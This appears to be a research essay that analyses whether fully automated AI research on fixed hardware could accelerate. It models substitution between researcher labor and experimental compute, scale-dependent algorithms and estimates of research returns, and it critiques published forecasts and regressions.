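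Next they trained models of many sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs, an older type of network, had up to 20.5 million. The newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size, but the saving from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale. The error above an irreducible minimum was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

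The other scale-dependent change corrected one of the most basic decisions in training, how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. The rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 put too little into data, partly because they had derived it from small training runs, which were a poor guide to large ones. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The two rules perform similarly over the range Kaplan's team tested but diverge beyond it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following Kaplan's rule at 2023 compute levels would have taken 3.7 times as much compute for the same performance.

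Gundlach and colleagues account for a total 3,360-fold gain when they extrapolate to 2023 compute levels. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For runs of 10^16 operations, roughly the scale of their own experiments, the total could be only about 20-fold.

The evidence that the slopes differ is good, but the size of the gain at the frontier is much less certain. The largest experimental runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than the 2023 runs. With the curves anchored at 10^16 operations, the total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues say that the results show "conclusively" that a single efficiency multiplier is the wrong model. That seems fair for the range tested, but the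 results don't establish how wrong that model is at the frontier.

### Rough values for the pass-through

If experiments are small and frontier runs are large, η is roughly the logarithm of the gain in small runs divided by the logarithm of the gain in frontier runs. The earlier value of 0.44 comes from rates that Cunningham and colleagues attribute to Gundlach's group. The current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper doesn't include those rates, but its totals for 2012–2023 imply a similar ratio. The table also uses two estimates of progress across all stages of training, both cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

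| Gain in small runs | Gain at the frontier | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year, pretraining only | 0.44 |
| 20-fold, 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold, 2012–2023 | 0.37 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year, all stages | 0.32 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 10-fold a year, all stages | 0.18 |

The last two rows probably understate η, since they compare pretraining gains in small runs with gains from every stage of training at the frontier. The later stages may also have come to need less compute in experiments, but some progress in those stages wouldn't help. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But such models take much more compute to run, so an experiment that has to run one for a long time could need more compute than before.

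The first two rows also assume very small experiments. A new algorithm with the same scale dependence as the Transformer would help medium-sized experiments more. If it cut the compute for a frontier run 100-fold, it would cut the compute for a run one-hundredth as large about 25-fold, since the advantage halves with each tenfold reduction in scale. For experiments of that size, η would be 0.7. The lab can run more experiments if they are smaller, but smaller experiments gain less from each new algorithm.

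All of these values are below the 0.8 needed for a lasting acceleration at returns of 1.25. However, they come from a period when labs had more compute every year, so they may not apply to a lab with a fixed stock of chips.

### Algorithms that need large runs

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for AI capability, C, in terms of algorithmic quality, A, and training compute, T. The conventional one is

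C = A × T

Here a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute in every run. Their alternative is a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only while A is smaller than T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until the lab trains with more compute.

Suppose A is 10, the frontier run has T = 100, and an experiment has T = 5. The frontier model's capability is 1,000 and the experimental model's is 25. If researchers raise A to 100, the frontier model becomes ten times as capable, but the experimental model stays at 25. Its pass-through is zero because the experiment was already too small to benefit. Neither model gains anything from a further rise in A to 1,000. Under the conventional formula, raising A from 10 to 1,000 would make both models 100 times as capable.

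In the alternative formula, a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would stall even with unlimited experiments, because the lab couldn't use the algorithms it found. Scale dependence can therefore limit both A_K and how much algorithmic progress improves the final model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, treats scale dependence as part of a plausible argument for or against such an explosion, depending on the rest of the model of AI research.

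Cunningham and colleagues caution that labs may have found algorithms that favor large runs because they were buying more compute every year and expected to use it. A lab with no prospect of more chips would have little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to validate them. It might instead develop methods that get more out of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement on fixed compute may still be feasible, but only with this kind of directed technical change.

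A lab with abundant AI researchers has much more to gain from A_K than from A_L, so it would certainly have the incentive, but the methods may not exist. Academic researchers have worked with little compute for years, yet the four post-2017 changes that Gundlach and colleagues reversed together had saved only a quarter of the compute in small runs. That is weak evidence against the caveat, because they chose components that large models had adopted and so would mostly have missed methods designed specifically for small runs.

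### Freezing the frontier

If a lab froze the capability of its frontier models, as Whitfill suggested to Davidson, K_train would fall in proportion to 1/A, and the number of near-frontier experiments would rise in proportion to A. Pass-through would be 1, even by the stricter definition of an experiment.

How much a lab gains from freezing capability depends on scale. As better algorithms shrink the training run needed to reach a fixed capability, the lab benefits less from algorithms like the Transformer, which help smaller runs less. In the extreme formula, a lab that freezes capability at 10,000 needs T = 100 however good its algorithms become, so it gains nothing from freezing, whereas under the conventional formula it gets the full benefit. The nanochat record lies between the two. The cost of reaching its fixed target has fallen a lot, but by far less than 600-fold once hardware improvements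 are excluded.

Freezing also has drawbacks. The lab gets more AI researchers of the same ability, while its rivals may be training better ones. When the lab unfreezes the frontier, it must apply its methods at a scale where it has never tested them. If A has risen 100-fold during the freeze, a training run with the original amount of compute will have 100 times the effective compute of any experiment the lab has treated as frontier-sized. Some of its discoveries may fail at that scale, as Kaplan's rule illustrates, and the lab would have to spend time and some large runs finding out which still worked. Freezing the frontier therefore looks useful for a limited period, which is roughly what Davidson claimed.

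### A decade of scarcer experiments

Davidson's Forethought note gives two other replies to the argument from near-frontier experiments. First, labs may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute, which amounts to a rising x. Second, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen considerably. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

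The premise is plausible. If training compute had grown 4.5-fold a year and the stock of chips 3.3-fold for the whole decade, the number of full-size runs the world's chips could support would have fallen about 22-fold. But the absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence against a bottleneck than it looks, because near-frontier experiments may have been plentiful at the start. If ρ = −0.4, these experiments and labor have equal shares today, and frontier labor has grown a thousandfold over that decade, the experiments' share at the start would have been about 2%. Losing most of them would then have slowed progress little until recently, so steady past progress is compatible with a bottleneck that is only now becoming serious.

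Gundlach and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how steady progress was. They describe a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it keeps the same twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers throughout, which means no progress by that measure. Efficiency relative to LSTMs rises exponentially because compute does, even though nobody discovers anything new. Historical estimates of algorithmic progress could therefore have stayed high even if researchers were making fewer discoveries.

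The history counts against the simplest version of the bottleneck, in which x is constant and compute is always the limiting input. Under the growth equation with returns of 1.25, research effort would have had to grow 2.4-fold a year to produce threefold annual progress. The number of full-size runs was falling by about 27% a year, so x would have had to grow 3.3-fold a year. It may have done so, since an experiment at a fixed capability level gets smaller relative to the frontier every year. But outsiders can't check, because it is unclear how labs divide their experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

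### Gains with a limit and gains without one

The long-run value of η also depends on whether labs run out of ways to reduce the chip time their experiments need. If a lab's code used half of its chips' capacity, and better use of the chips alone cut the time per experiment by a factor of 1.5 every year, the lab would reach full capacity in about 21 months. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of pretraining data to be a one-time boost too, but they think the supply of data for later stages of training might keep growing, perhaps with help from AI systems that design training tasks.

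Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, though, these gains are rare and large. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain at 2023 compute levels, while most scale-invariant changes save less than a factor of 1.5. An η estimated over a few years could be quite misleading if no architecture change occurred in that period.

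This pattern is evidence against a high η. The improvements that help small experiments as much as frontier runs together give less than a tenfold gain, whereas those that seem open-ended have helped large runs more. A lab on fixed hardware would need open-ended improvements that also work at small scale, and the two largest gains in this history were not of that kind.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the research organization METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human work on this problem costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup, according to interviews with contributors. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run, and better agents may go further, but it suggests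 that cheap AI labor could use up the easy savings in small-scale training fairly quickly.

### Shrinking, stopping and choosing experiments

Labs can also save compute by stopping experiments early. Gundlach and colleagues did this when they chose learning rates, which set how much each training step changes a model. At each of 11 model sizes, they tried eight learning rates, giving each trial 5% of the recommended training data. The eight trials together therefore used less than half the compute of one full run. They then fitted a curve to the best rates and used it to set the rate for every model size in the scaling experiments.

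Stopping each trial after 5% of training cuts its compute 20-fold, and the trials still identify the best learning rate if the rate that is best early in training is also best at the end. Shortening trials further gets harder because each one has to run long enough for the differences between settings to exceed the noise. The saving counts as compute-augmenting progress (A_K) only if software applies the stopping rule without a researcher watching every run.

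Extrapolating from small models has no such obvious limit, because frontier runs can keep growing while experiments stay the same size. But a lab that relied on small runs alone would risk discarding algorithms that work well at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in a small run, and that some algorithms might even do worse at small scale and better at large scale. A lab can reduce this risk by testing each idea at several sizes and looking at the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and Transformers, but the larger tests use some of the compute that small runs save.

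Better judgment about which experiments to run would also save compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. A win rate doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions would save. If one in ten of a lab's experiments is useful, perfect selection would cut its compute needs tenfold at most, and a lab whose researchers already choose well has less to gain.

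## Separating the two effects in data

A forecast for research on fixed hardware needs both σ and the growth of A_K. The natural evidence is how AI companies have combined researchers and chips as prices changed, but it may not separate the two effects. A lab that buys more compute per researcher could have the same accounts whether it is replacing expensive people with cheaper chips or responding to a change in how much research a chip or a person can do.

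### Why past data fit any elasticity

*Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) is the classic treatment of this problem. According to Oberfield and Raval, it shows that one can't determine the elasticity of substitution from data over time on output, inputs and marginal products alone.

Each year of data gives one mix of inputs, the output from that mix, and the rate at which one input could replace the other at that mix. To find σ, an economist needs to know how that rate changes with the mix while technology stays the same. But technology also changes from year to year, so she never observes two mixes that she knows were used with the same technology.

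The CES function shows how complete the problem is. If we know output, both inputs and the compute share for some year, we can solve for the two efficiency indices:

A_K = (Y/K) × (s_K/α)^(1/ρ)

A_L = (Y/L) × [(1−s_K)/(1−α)]^(1/ρ)

For any nonzero ρ, we can calculate values of A_K and A_L for each year that fit the data exactly. Suppose a lab's compute per researcher doubles while compute's share of spending rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If σ is 0.71, A_L must have risen 5.5-fold relative to A_K, leaving effective compute scarcer relative to effective labor than before. If σ is 2, A_K must have risen 12.5% relative to A_L. Both values of σ fit the data equally well, but only σ = 0.71 implies that research hits a ceiling as labor becomes abundant.

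Oberfield and Raval say that identifying σ requires changes in input prices that are independent of the bias of technical change. A fire at a chip factory might provide such a change, since it would raise the price of compute for reasons unrelated to algorithms. The alternative is to restrict how technology can change, for example by assuming that each index grows at a constant rate.

León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) defend this alternative in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*. They used Monte Carlo simulations, generating artificial data from known parameters and checking which methods recovered them. They found that an economist can recover both σ and the bias under some conditions. The best method estimated the production function together with the first-order conditions, which link each input's price to its marginal product. Normalizing the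 function at a common baseline improved the results further. However, this does not overturn the 1978 result, because the method works only if the assumed form of technical change is roughly right. Oberfield and Raval report that estimates of σ from economy-wide data still range from 0.5 to 1.5.

Even the joint method can't be used for AI research, because it needs a yearly series for output and nobody has measured research effort or algorithmic progress year by year with any precision. Researchers can estimate only the first-order conditions, and single equations of this kind performed worse in the simulations.

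### Four labs and two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu had to work with such an equation. They assumed that each lab chooses research compute and staff to reach its desired research effort at the lowest cost. For the CES function, this gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(p_L/p_K)

where H is human staff, p_L is the wage and p_K is the price of a unit of compute. If we plot compute per employee against the relative price of labor, both in logarithms, the slope is σ.

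Whitfill and Wu collected data through 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). These periods add up to 25 firm-years, but they report 27 in their regressions. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. The best wage data came from the financial statements of DeepMind and, for 2016–2018, OpenAI. They filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used rental rates for the chips each company probably had that year, adjusted for the chips' speed. Training compute came from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Where a company released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's figure.

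The estimate of σ was 2.58 with raw compute as the input and an allowance for permanent differences between companies. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 with an allowance for errors in the underlying data. By this estimate, labor and compute are strong substitutes.

They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which in practice meant adding training compute to the regression as a control. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.

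Both results come from the fact that, in the data, labs' spending on compute grew faster than their spending on staff. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, so in the raw-compute regression labs spent a growing share of their budgets on the input that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier-experiments regression, labs therefore spent a growing share on the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do with complements.

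Neither regression uses measured research compute. Both assume it is one third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. Once the frontier-experiments regression controls for training compute, research compute adds no information, and only variation in headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 is therefore a weak basis for any conclusion about experiments, because it means only that, for a given amount of training compute, a lab had about 0.1% more employees when wages were 1% higher relative to the price of compute.

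Some of the compute figures are also far too low. A commenter on the forum version of the study calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that such an error doesn't bias the slope as long as it is unrelated to the relative price of labor and compute. That is correct, but the relative price has risen for a decade, so the error is related to it if the gap between the compute used for a lab's released models and its total research compute has steadily widened or narrowed over the same period.

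In the forum version, Whitfill and Wu leaned toward the frontier-experiments estimate. They argued that adding training compute should not have changed the slope if the raw-compute regression were right. They acknowledged that this reasoning was "far from airtight", and they don't favor either estimate in the paper. The slope would also change if the raw-compute regression had merely left out a steadily rising A_K. Training compute has risen steadily too, so adding it would capture some of the effect of the missing efficiency gains. The change in slope is a sign that something is wrong with the raw-compute regression, but it doesn't show that labs need near-frontier experiments.

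Whitfill and Wu got similar results when they varied the sample, for instance by dropping 2024, when AI systems may already have contributed to research. They list other problems that such checks can't fix, including that much of the variation comes from companies scaling up training over time. Labs' demand for researchers may itself push up wages, and the study treats all workers as equally skilled. The data can't show whether faster or smarter workers could replace compute, because labs could not hire workers who think ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

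### Adding efficiency to the regression

Davidson's argument that better algorithms make experiments cheaper also affects these estimates. In the forum discussion, Whitfill acknowledged that if Davidson is right, the regression with raw compute is wrong because it understates how fast compute got cheaper. He therefore assumed that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months, an estimate from Epoch AI, and reran the regression, which gave a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10.

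That would be a remarkable change, from strong substitutes to something close to Cobb–Douglas. However, the equation he gives appears to contain a slip. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the cost-minimizing ratio of compute to labor, with A_K equal to A and A_L equal to 1, gives

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(p_L/p_K) + (σ−1) ln A

A rise in A makes effective compute cheaper, so the lab wants more of it, which contributes σ ln A. But the lab also needs fewer chips for any given amount of effective compute, which contributes −ln A. The equation in Whitfill's comment, as printed, includes A in the relative price but not in the quantity of compute, so it omits the −ln A term.

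We can't tell from the comment alone whether his calculation had the same omission, but the size of the result suggests that it did. We can see this by working with growth rates.

### How the assumed trend determines the answer

When every series in a regression rises steadily, the slope depends mostly on the ratio of their growth rates. Let k be the growth rate of compute per employee, p the growth rate of the price of labor relative to compute, and m the growth rate of A_K minus that of A_L. All three are continuous annual rates, so a doubling every year is ln 2, or 0.69. The corrected equation, with labor's efficiency included, implies that k = σp + (σ−1)m, and therefore

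σ = (k+m)/(p+m)

If m is zero, this is k/p, for which the raw-compute regression gave 2.58. If Whitfill left A out of the quantity, his new slope of 0.89 was k/(p+m). A doubling every eight months means m is 1.04. Solving the two equations gives p = 0.55 and k = 1.41, so labor became 73% more expensive relative to compute every year, and compute per employee grew about fourfold. With these values, the corrected formula gives σ of about 1.5.

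This arithmetic uses reported figures and does not replace running the corrected regression on the data. It also assumes that trends dominate. If they do, the corrected equation could not have produced 0.89, because compute per employee grew faster than the relative price of labor. For any positive m, the numerator is therefore larger than the denominator and σ is above 1.

The next table keeps k and p at these values and varies only the assumption about efficiency.

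| Assumed yearly change in A_K relative to A_L | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| Tenfold rise | 1.3 |
| 2.8-fold rise (doubling every eight months) | 1.5 |
| 1.6-fold rise (the same progress with η = 0.44) | 1.9 |
| No change | 2.6 |
| 1.3-fold fall | 4.0 |
| 5.5-fold fall | 0.26 |

The jump in the last row is easier to understand if we rewrite the formula as

σ − 1 = (k−p)/(p+m)

The numerator is the growth of compute spending relative to labor spending. It is positive in these data, which means labs shifted their budgets toward compute. The denominator is the rate at which effective labor becomes more expensive relative to effective compute. If the denominator is positive, labs shifted toward the input that was getting relatively cheaper, so σ is above 1, and if it is negative, σ is below 1. No positive elasticity fits the trends if A_K falls by a factor of between about 1.7 and 4.1 a year relative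 to A_L.

The last row restates Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model. In that model, the research value of a unit of compute falls as training runs grow, because each experiment takes more compute. Algorithmic gains don't offset this, since they cancel out of the number of experiments. If headcount grows 35% a year, the value of k implies that training compute grows 5.5-fold, so A_K must fall by the same factor. The trends then give an elasticity of 0.26. The regression gave −0.10 partly because it also uses movements around the trends, and partly because it estimated the coefficient on training compute freely, although the theory requires that coefficient to be 1−σ.

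The two published elasticities mainly reflect two assumptions about the growth of A_K. Researchers who believe that experiments now need much less compute will conclude that labor and compute are substitutes, while those who believe that experiments need much more will conclude that they are complements. Four companies' spending records can't be used to determine which assumption is right without an independent measurement of A_K.

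Comparing labs within the same year would avoid part of the problem by removing any efficiency gain that all labs share. But chip prices are similar for everyone, so the comparison would depend almost entirely on wage differences among four companies. Whitfill and Wu also tried using local wages to isolate price changes that the labs did not cause, and got similar results, which they left out for brevity. This method works only if local wages don't simply follow the same upward trend as everything else.

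### Counting the same savings twice

Estimates of the returns to research, r, can contain a related error. On a path of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Most estimates measure effort by counting people, chips or both. If each chip supported more experiments every year, true effort grew faster than the count, so the estimate of r is too high.

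Suppose that compute's share was constant in the past and that A_K = A^η, as before. Human researchers did the work, so A_L stayed at 1. The growth equation is then

dA/dt = θA^φ × [(A^η K)^(s_K) × L^(1−s_K)]^λ

Collecting the powers of A gives

dA/dt = θA^(φ + λ·s_K·η) × [K^(s_K) × L^(1−s_K)]^λ

An analyst who measures effort with raw compute reads the whole exponent on A as the effect of past ideas on new ones. Her estimate, φ_raw, is φ + λ·s_K·η, which already contains the savings on experiments. The corresponding returns satisfy

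1/r = 1/r_raw + s_K × η

If φ = 0, λ = 1, the compute share is 0.6 and η = 0.7, her φ_raw is 0.42, and she measures returns of 1.7 when the true figure is 1. If AI systems then take over all cognitive labor while the chips stay fixed and σ is 1, the exponent on A is φ plus 0.42 for experiments needing less compute and 0.4 for more AI labor. The total is 0.82, which is below 1, so progress slows. She gets the same total if she starts from φ_raw and uses raw compute (0.42 + 0.4). But if she starts from φ_raw and also multiplies compute by A^η, she counts the 0.42 twice, gets 1.24, which is above 1, and wrongly forecasts an explosion.

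Leaving A_K out of the forecast is safe only at σ = 1, where the compute share is constant. If labor and compute are complements, abundant labor raises the compute share toward 1, and future savings on experiments matter more than past ones did. The analyst then has to subtract the past savings from φ_raw before adding the future ones.

The correction can change whether the earlier condition for complements, η > 1/r, is met, because the r in that condition excludes compute savings on experiments. Suppose r_raw is 1.25, compute's past share was 0.5 and experiments gained fully from general progress (η = 1). Using r_raw, the condition would be met. But the true r is only 0.77, so research on fixed hardware slows down even though the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labor.

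Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r_raw this way in 2025 from data on OpenAI. They put continuous growth at 1.3 a year for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, with a compute share of 0.67. Effort therefore grew at 1.15 a year, which makes r_raw about 0.96. They cautioned that OpenAI also draws on outside research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly, so the true returns could be higher. Their other method, which counted published papers, gave central estimates above 1 for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, with very wide ranges.

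Ho and Whitfill then considered fixed compute with σ = 1, which cuts the effective returns to a third and puts all of their estimates below 1. The OpenAI estimate already reflects any reduction in the compute that experiments need, because its returns are measured with raw compute. With η at 0.44, for example, the returns without that reduction would be about 0.75. The paper counts are harder to interpret, because the number of papers may rise when experiments need less compute.

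In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate r mainly from numbers of researchers. They cite Epoch AI's central estimates, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. For algorithms in general, they compare a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in the programming workforce, which gives a very rough r of 4. After allowing for improvements that training efficiency doesn't measure, such as better prompting and new capabilities, their best guess is about 1 to 4.

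An estimate based only on headcount includes the effects of growing hardware and of experiments that need less compute in the contribution of researchers. On fixed hardware, new chips no longer contribute, but the compute needed per experiment can keep falling. Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. They argue against assuming a complete stall partly because efficiency gains let labs run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms improved until a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run such an experiment. This is a sound reason to limit the deduction, but a modeller who takes 0.5–2 from their report and then adds A_K to the growth equation counts the efficiency gains twice.

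We can check the size of Eth and Davidson's cut with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates. Dividing 1.1 by staff growth of 0.85 gives a headcount-only r of 1.3. With fixed hardware and σ = 1, the effective r is 0.32, a quarter as large. A cut of one half would be right if compute's share were about 0.4, well below the 0.59 to 0.87 in company accounts. Eth and Davidson's adjustment therefore looks too small, unless σ is above 1 or abundant AI labor can find experiment savings that human researchers never had time to look for.

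Cunningham and colleagues use an r of about 1 because they take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year. Their measure of effort also counts raw compute. With equal shares and η at 0.44, the returns without savings on experiments would be 0.82.

### Varying labor and compute on purpose

Newer records from the labs may not be easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started below 1%. This growth may have little bearing on σ, because OpenAI's research is not fully automated and AI systems may simply have taken over programming that people used to do. In a fully automated lab, more efficient AI labor would increase the share of chips used for AI labor only if σ were above 1, so similar growth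 there could be evidence that labor can replace experiments.

An experiment could avoid these ambiguities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give research teams randomized amounts of labor and experimental compute. If all the teams start on the same date with the same tools and algorithms, A_K and A_L are the same for every team. Differences in results then come from the mix of inputs, luck and team skill, and randomization evens out the last two if there are enough teams.

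The simplest design has four groups: one with the usual amounts of labor and compute, one with extra labor, one with extra compute, and one with extra amounts of both. The gain from increasing both inputs gives λ, the penalty for crowding. The product of the separate gains from labor and compute equals the gain from increasing both if σ is 1, and is smaller if the inputs are complements.

The table assumes α = 0.5 and λ = 1, so multiplying both inputs by some factor multiplies the pace by the same factor.

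| Increase in each input | Gain from one input, ρ = −0.4 | Gain from one input, ρ = 0 | Product of separate gains as a share of the joint gain, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.38 | 1.41 | 95% |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 3.2 | 60% |

At ρ = 0 the product is 100% of the joint gain in both rows. A lab that doubled the inputs would have to measure research progress to within a few percent to distinguish the two values of ρ, which seems hopeless when one lucky idea can account for most of a team's progress in a year. With a tenfold increase, the gap is large enough that a trial with a realistic number of teams might detect it.

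Hiring ten times as many people for an experiment is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labor instead, which would be cheaper and allow much larger increases. With a thousand times the labor and fixed compute, the predicted pace is 4.9 if ρ is −0.4 and 32 if ρ is 0. However, AI systems may be much better at some research tasks than others, so if extra AI labor adds little, the lab may lack good judgment rather than compute.

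The length of the trial also affects what it measures. In a long trial, a team with abundant labor might invent a training method that needs less compute, and its A_K would rise above the other teams'. In a short trial, teams would have no time to develop methods that suit their new mix of inputs, so the trial would measure a short-run σ, which could be well below the long-run value. A lab could deal with this by running a long trial, giving any new methods to all the teams, and then repeating the comparison.

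Ho and Whitfill also recommend randomizing compute budgets, but they acknowledge that very few organizations have enough compute to test whether an innovation works at the scale of the largest training runs. Trials with small models could therefore show that labor easily replaces small experiments without showing whether it can replace near-frontier ones.

### Asking the managers

The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to survey research managers. The managers would estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, and twice as much of both.

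Estimating σ requires all three answers. On the forum, one commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times from doubling its chips. If doubling both would raise output 1.77-fold, the product of those two gains, the guesses imply that σ is 1, with a noticeable crowding penalty. If it would double output, they imply that σ is about 0.46.

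This example also shows that the survey would be fragile, because few managers can reliably tell a 1.77-fold gain from a twofold one. Asking about tenfold changes would produce larger differences between the answers, but managers have less experience of such changes. The question should also specify a period and whether methods may change. If a manager imagines what twice the staff could do this month, the answer reflects σ at today's A_K. Over three years, the extra staff might invent training methods that need less compute, so an answer for that period could mix σ with the growth of A_K.

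### Measuring experiments per unit of compute

Measuring the growth of A_K takes observations at two or more dates, so a one-time trial isn't enough. A lab could keep a fixed set of research questions, such as which of two optimizers trains a model of a given size with less computation. Every six months, teams of the same size and ability would answer the questions to the same standard of confidence, using the best current methods. If they needed half as much computation as before, A_K would have doubled for questions of that kind. The lab should count operations instead of dollars or chip-hours, so that it doesn't mistake faster chips for better algorithms.

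The set should include some questions whose difficulty stays the same and some whose difficulty grows with the frontier, such as whether a change remains stable at one hundredth the size of the current largest run. The two kinds could give very different values of η. The lab would also need to track how its real research divides between them, since an average with the wrong weights would be misleading.

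Repeating the randomized trial alongside these measurements would show whether σ was changing too. Suppose the gain from ten times the labor, with fixed compute, rises from 2.4-fold in one trial to 2.8-fold in the next. Either a rise in ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 or a 1.8-fold rise in A_K with no change in ρ would explain this, since a lab with more effective compute can make better use of extra people. If the fixed questions took as much computation as before, σ must have risen. If the computation they took fell by a factor of 1.8, the gain in A_K would account for the whole change.

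## Where published forecasting models place each effect

The available data fit many combinations of σ and growth in A_K, so anyone building a forecasting model has to choose one. The choice is often hard to see. A model with no term for reductions in the compute each experiment needs may still include their effect in another parameter.

### A Cobb–Douglas lab with fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates a lab that has just automated all of its research. In the notation used here, the research equation is

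dA/dt = θA^φ × [K^α × L^(1−α)]^λ, with L proportional to A

Davidson and Houlden's model holds compute, K, fixed and sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, to 1. Better software adds AI labor but does not multiply K. The software level, A, doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that A has recently doubled every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six months.

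Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.75. At these values, each doubling of software raises the pace of research by only about 3.5%. The returns also shrink as software nears a limit, which they guess is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency away. In the median case, the pace peaks at less than a third above its starting level, about a sixth of the way to the limit.

The main result is a roughly 60% chance that the lab fits more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it fits in more than ten. The forecast assumes that half of recent progress came from added compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years of software progress at the recent pace. To fit that into one year, software must improve at an average of six times its recent pace.

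Most of that has to come from the initial speedup, the jump in pace when the lab first automates its research. Forethought draws this speedup from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8 and equal probability for each doubling. The draw has a 60% chance of exceeding 6 and a 17% chance of exceeding 20. The full simulation gives 57% and 18% for the corresponding headline results. The match is partly luck, because some simulated labs speed up later and others slow down. Still, it suggests the guess about the initial speedup largely determines the forecast.

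The initial speedup depends directly on σ. Davidson and Houlden suppose that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their simplest calculation, the extra numbers raise the pace 2.8-fold after an allowance for crowding, and the extra speed raises it 5.5-fold, for a total of about 15. The same labor would give a total speedup of 7.5 at ρ = −0.2 and 4.3 at ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling of 5.7 is below the sixfold average that the headline result requires.

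The next table shows such a lab over its first year, using the median values of φ and λ. The rows with complements omit the limit on software, which would lower their values somewhat.

| ρ | Pass-through to experiments (η) | Starting pace | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (published medians) | no separate term | 8 | about 4 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.44 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
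| −0.4 | 0 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| −0.4 | 0.44 | 4.3 | 1.5 |

η is still measured against training efficiency, so each doubling of software in labor units has half the usual effect on A_K. Mild complementarity cuts the first year's progress by more than half, and experiments that need less compute recover less than half of that loss.

Even those gains may be too large, because the published returns already include some savings on experiments. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raise this to about 4 to include improvements that training efficiency does not measure, then lower it to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows. The original estimate counts only researchers as an input, so adding A_K without lowering φ would count some of the savings twice.

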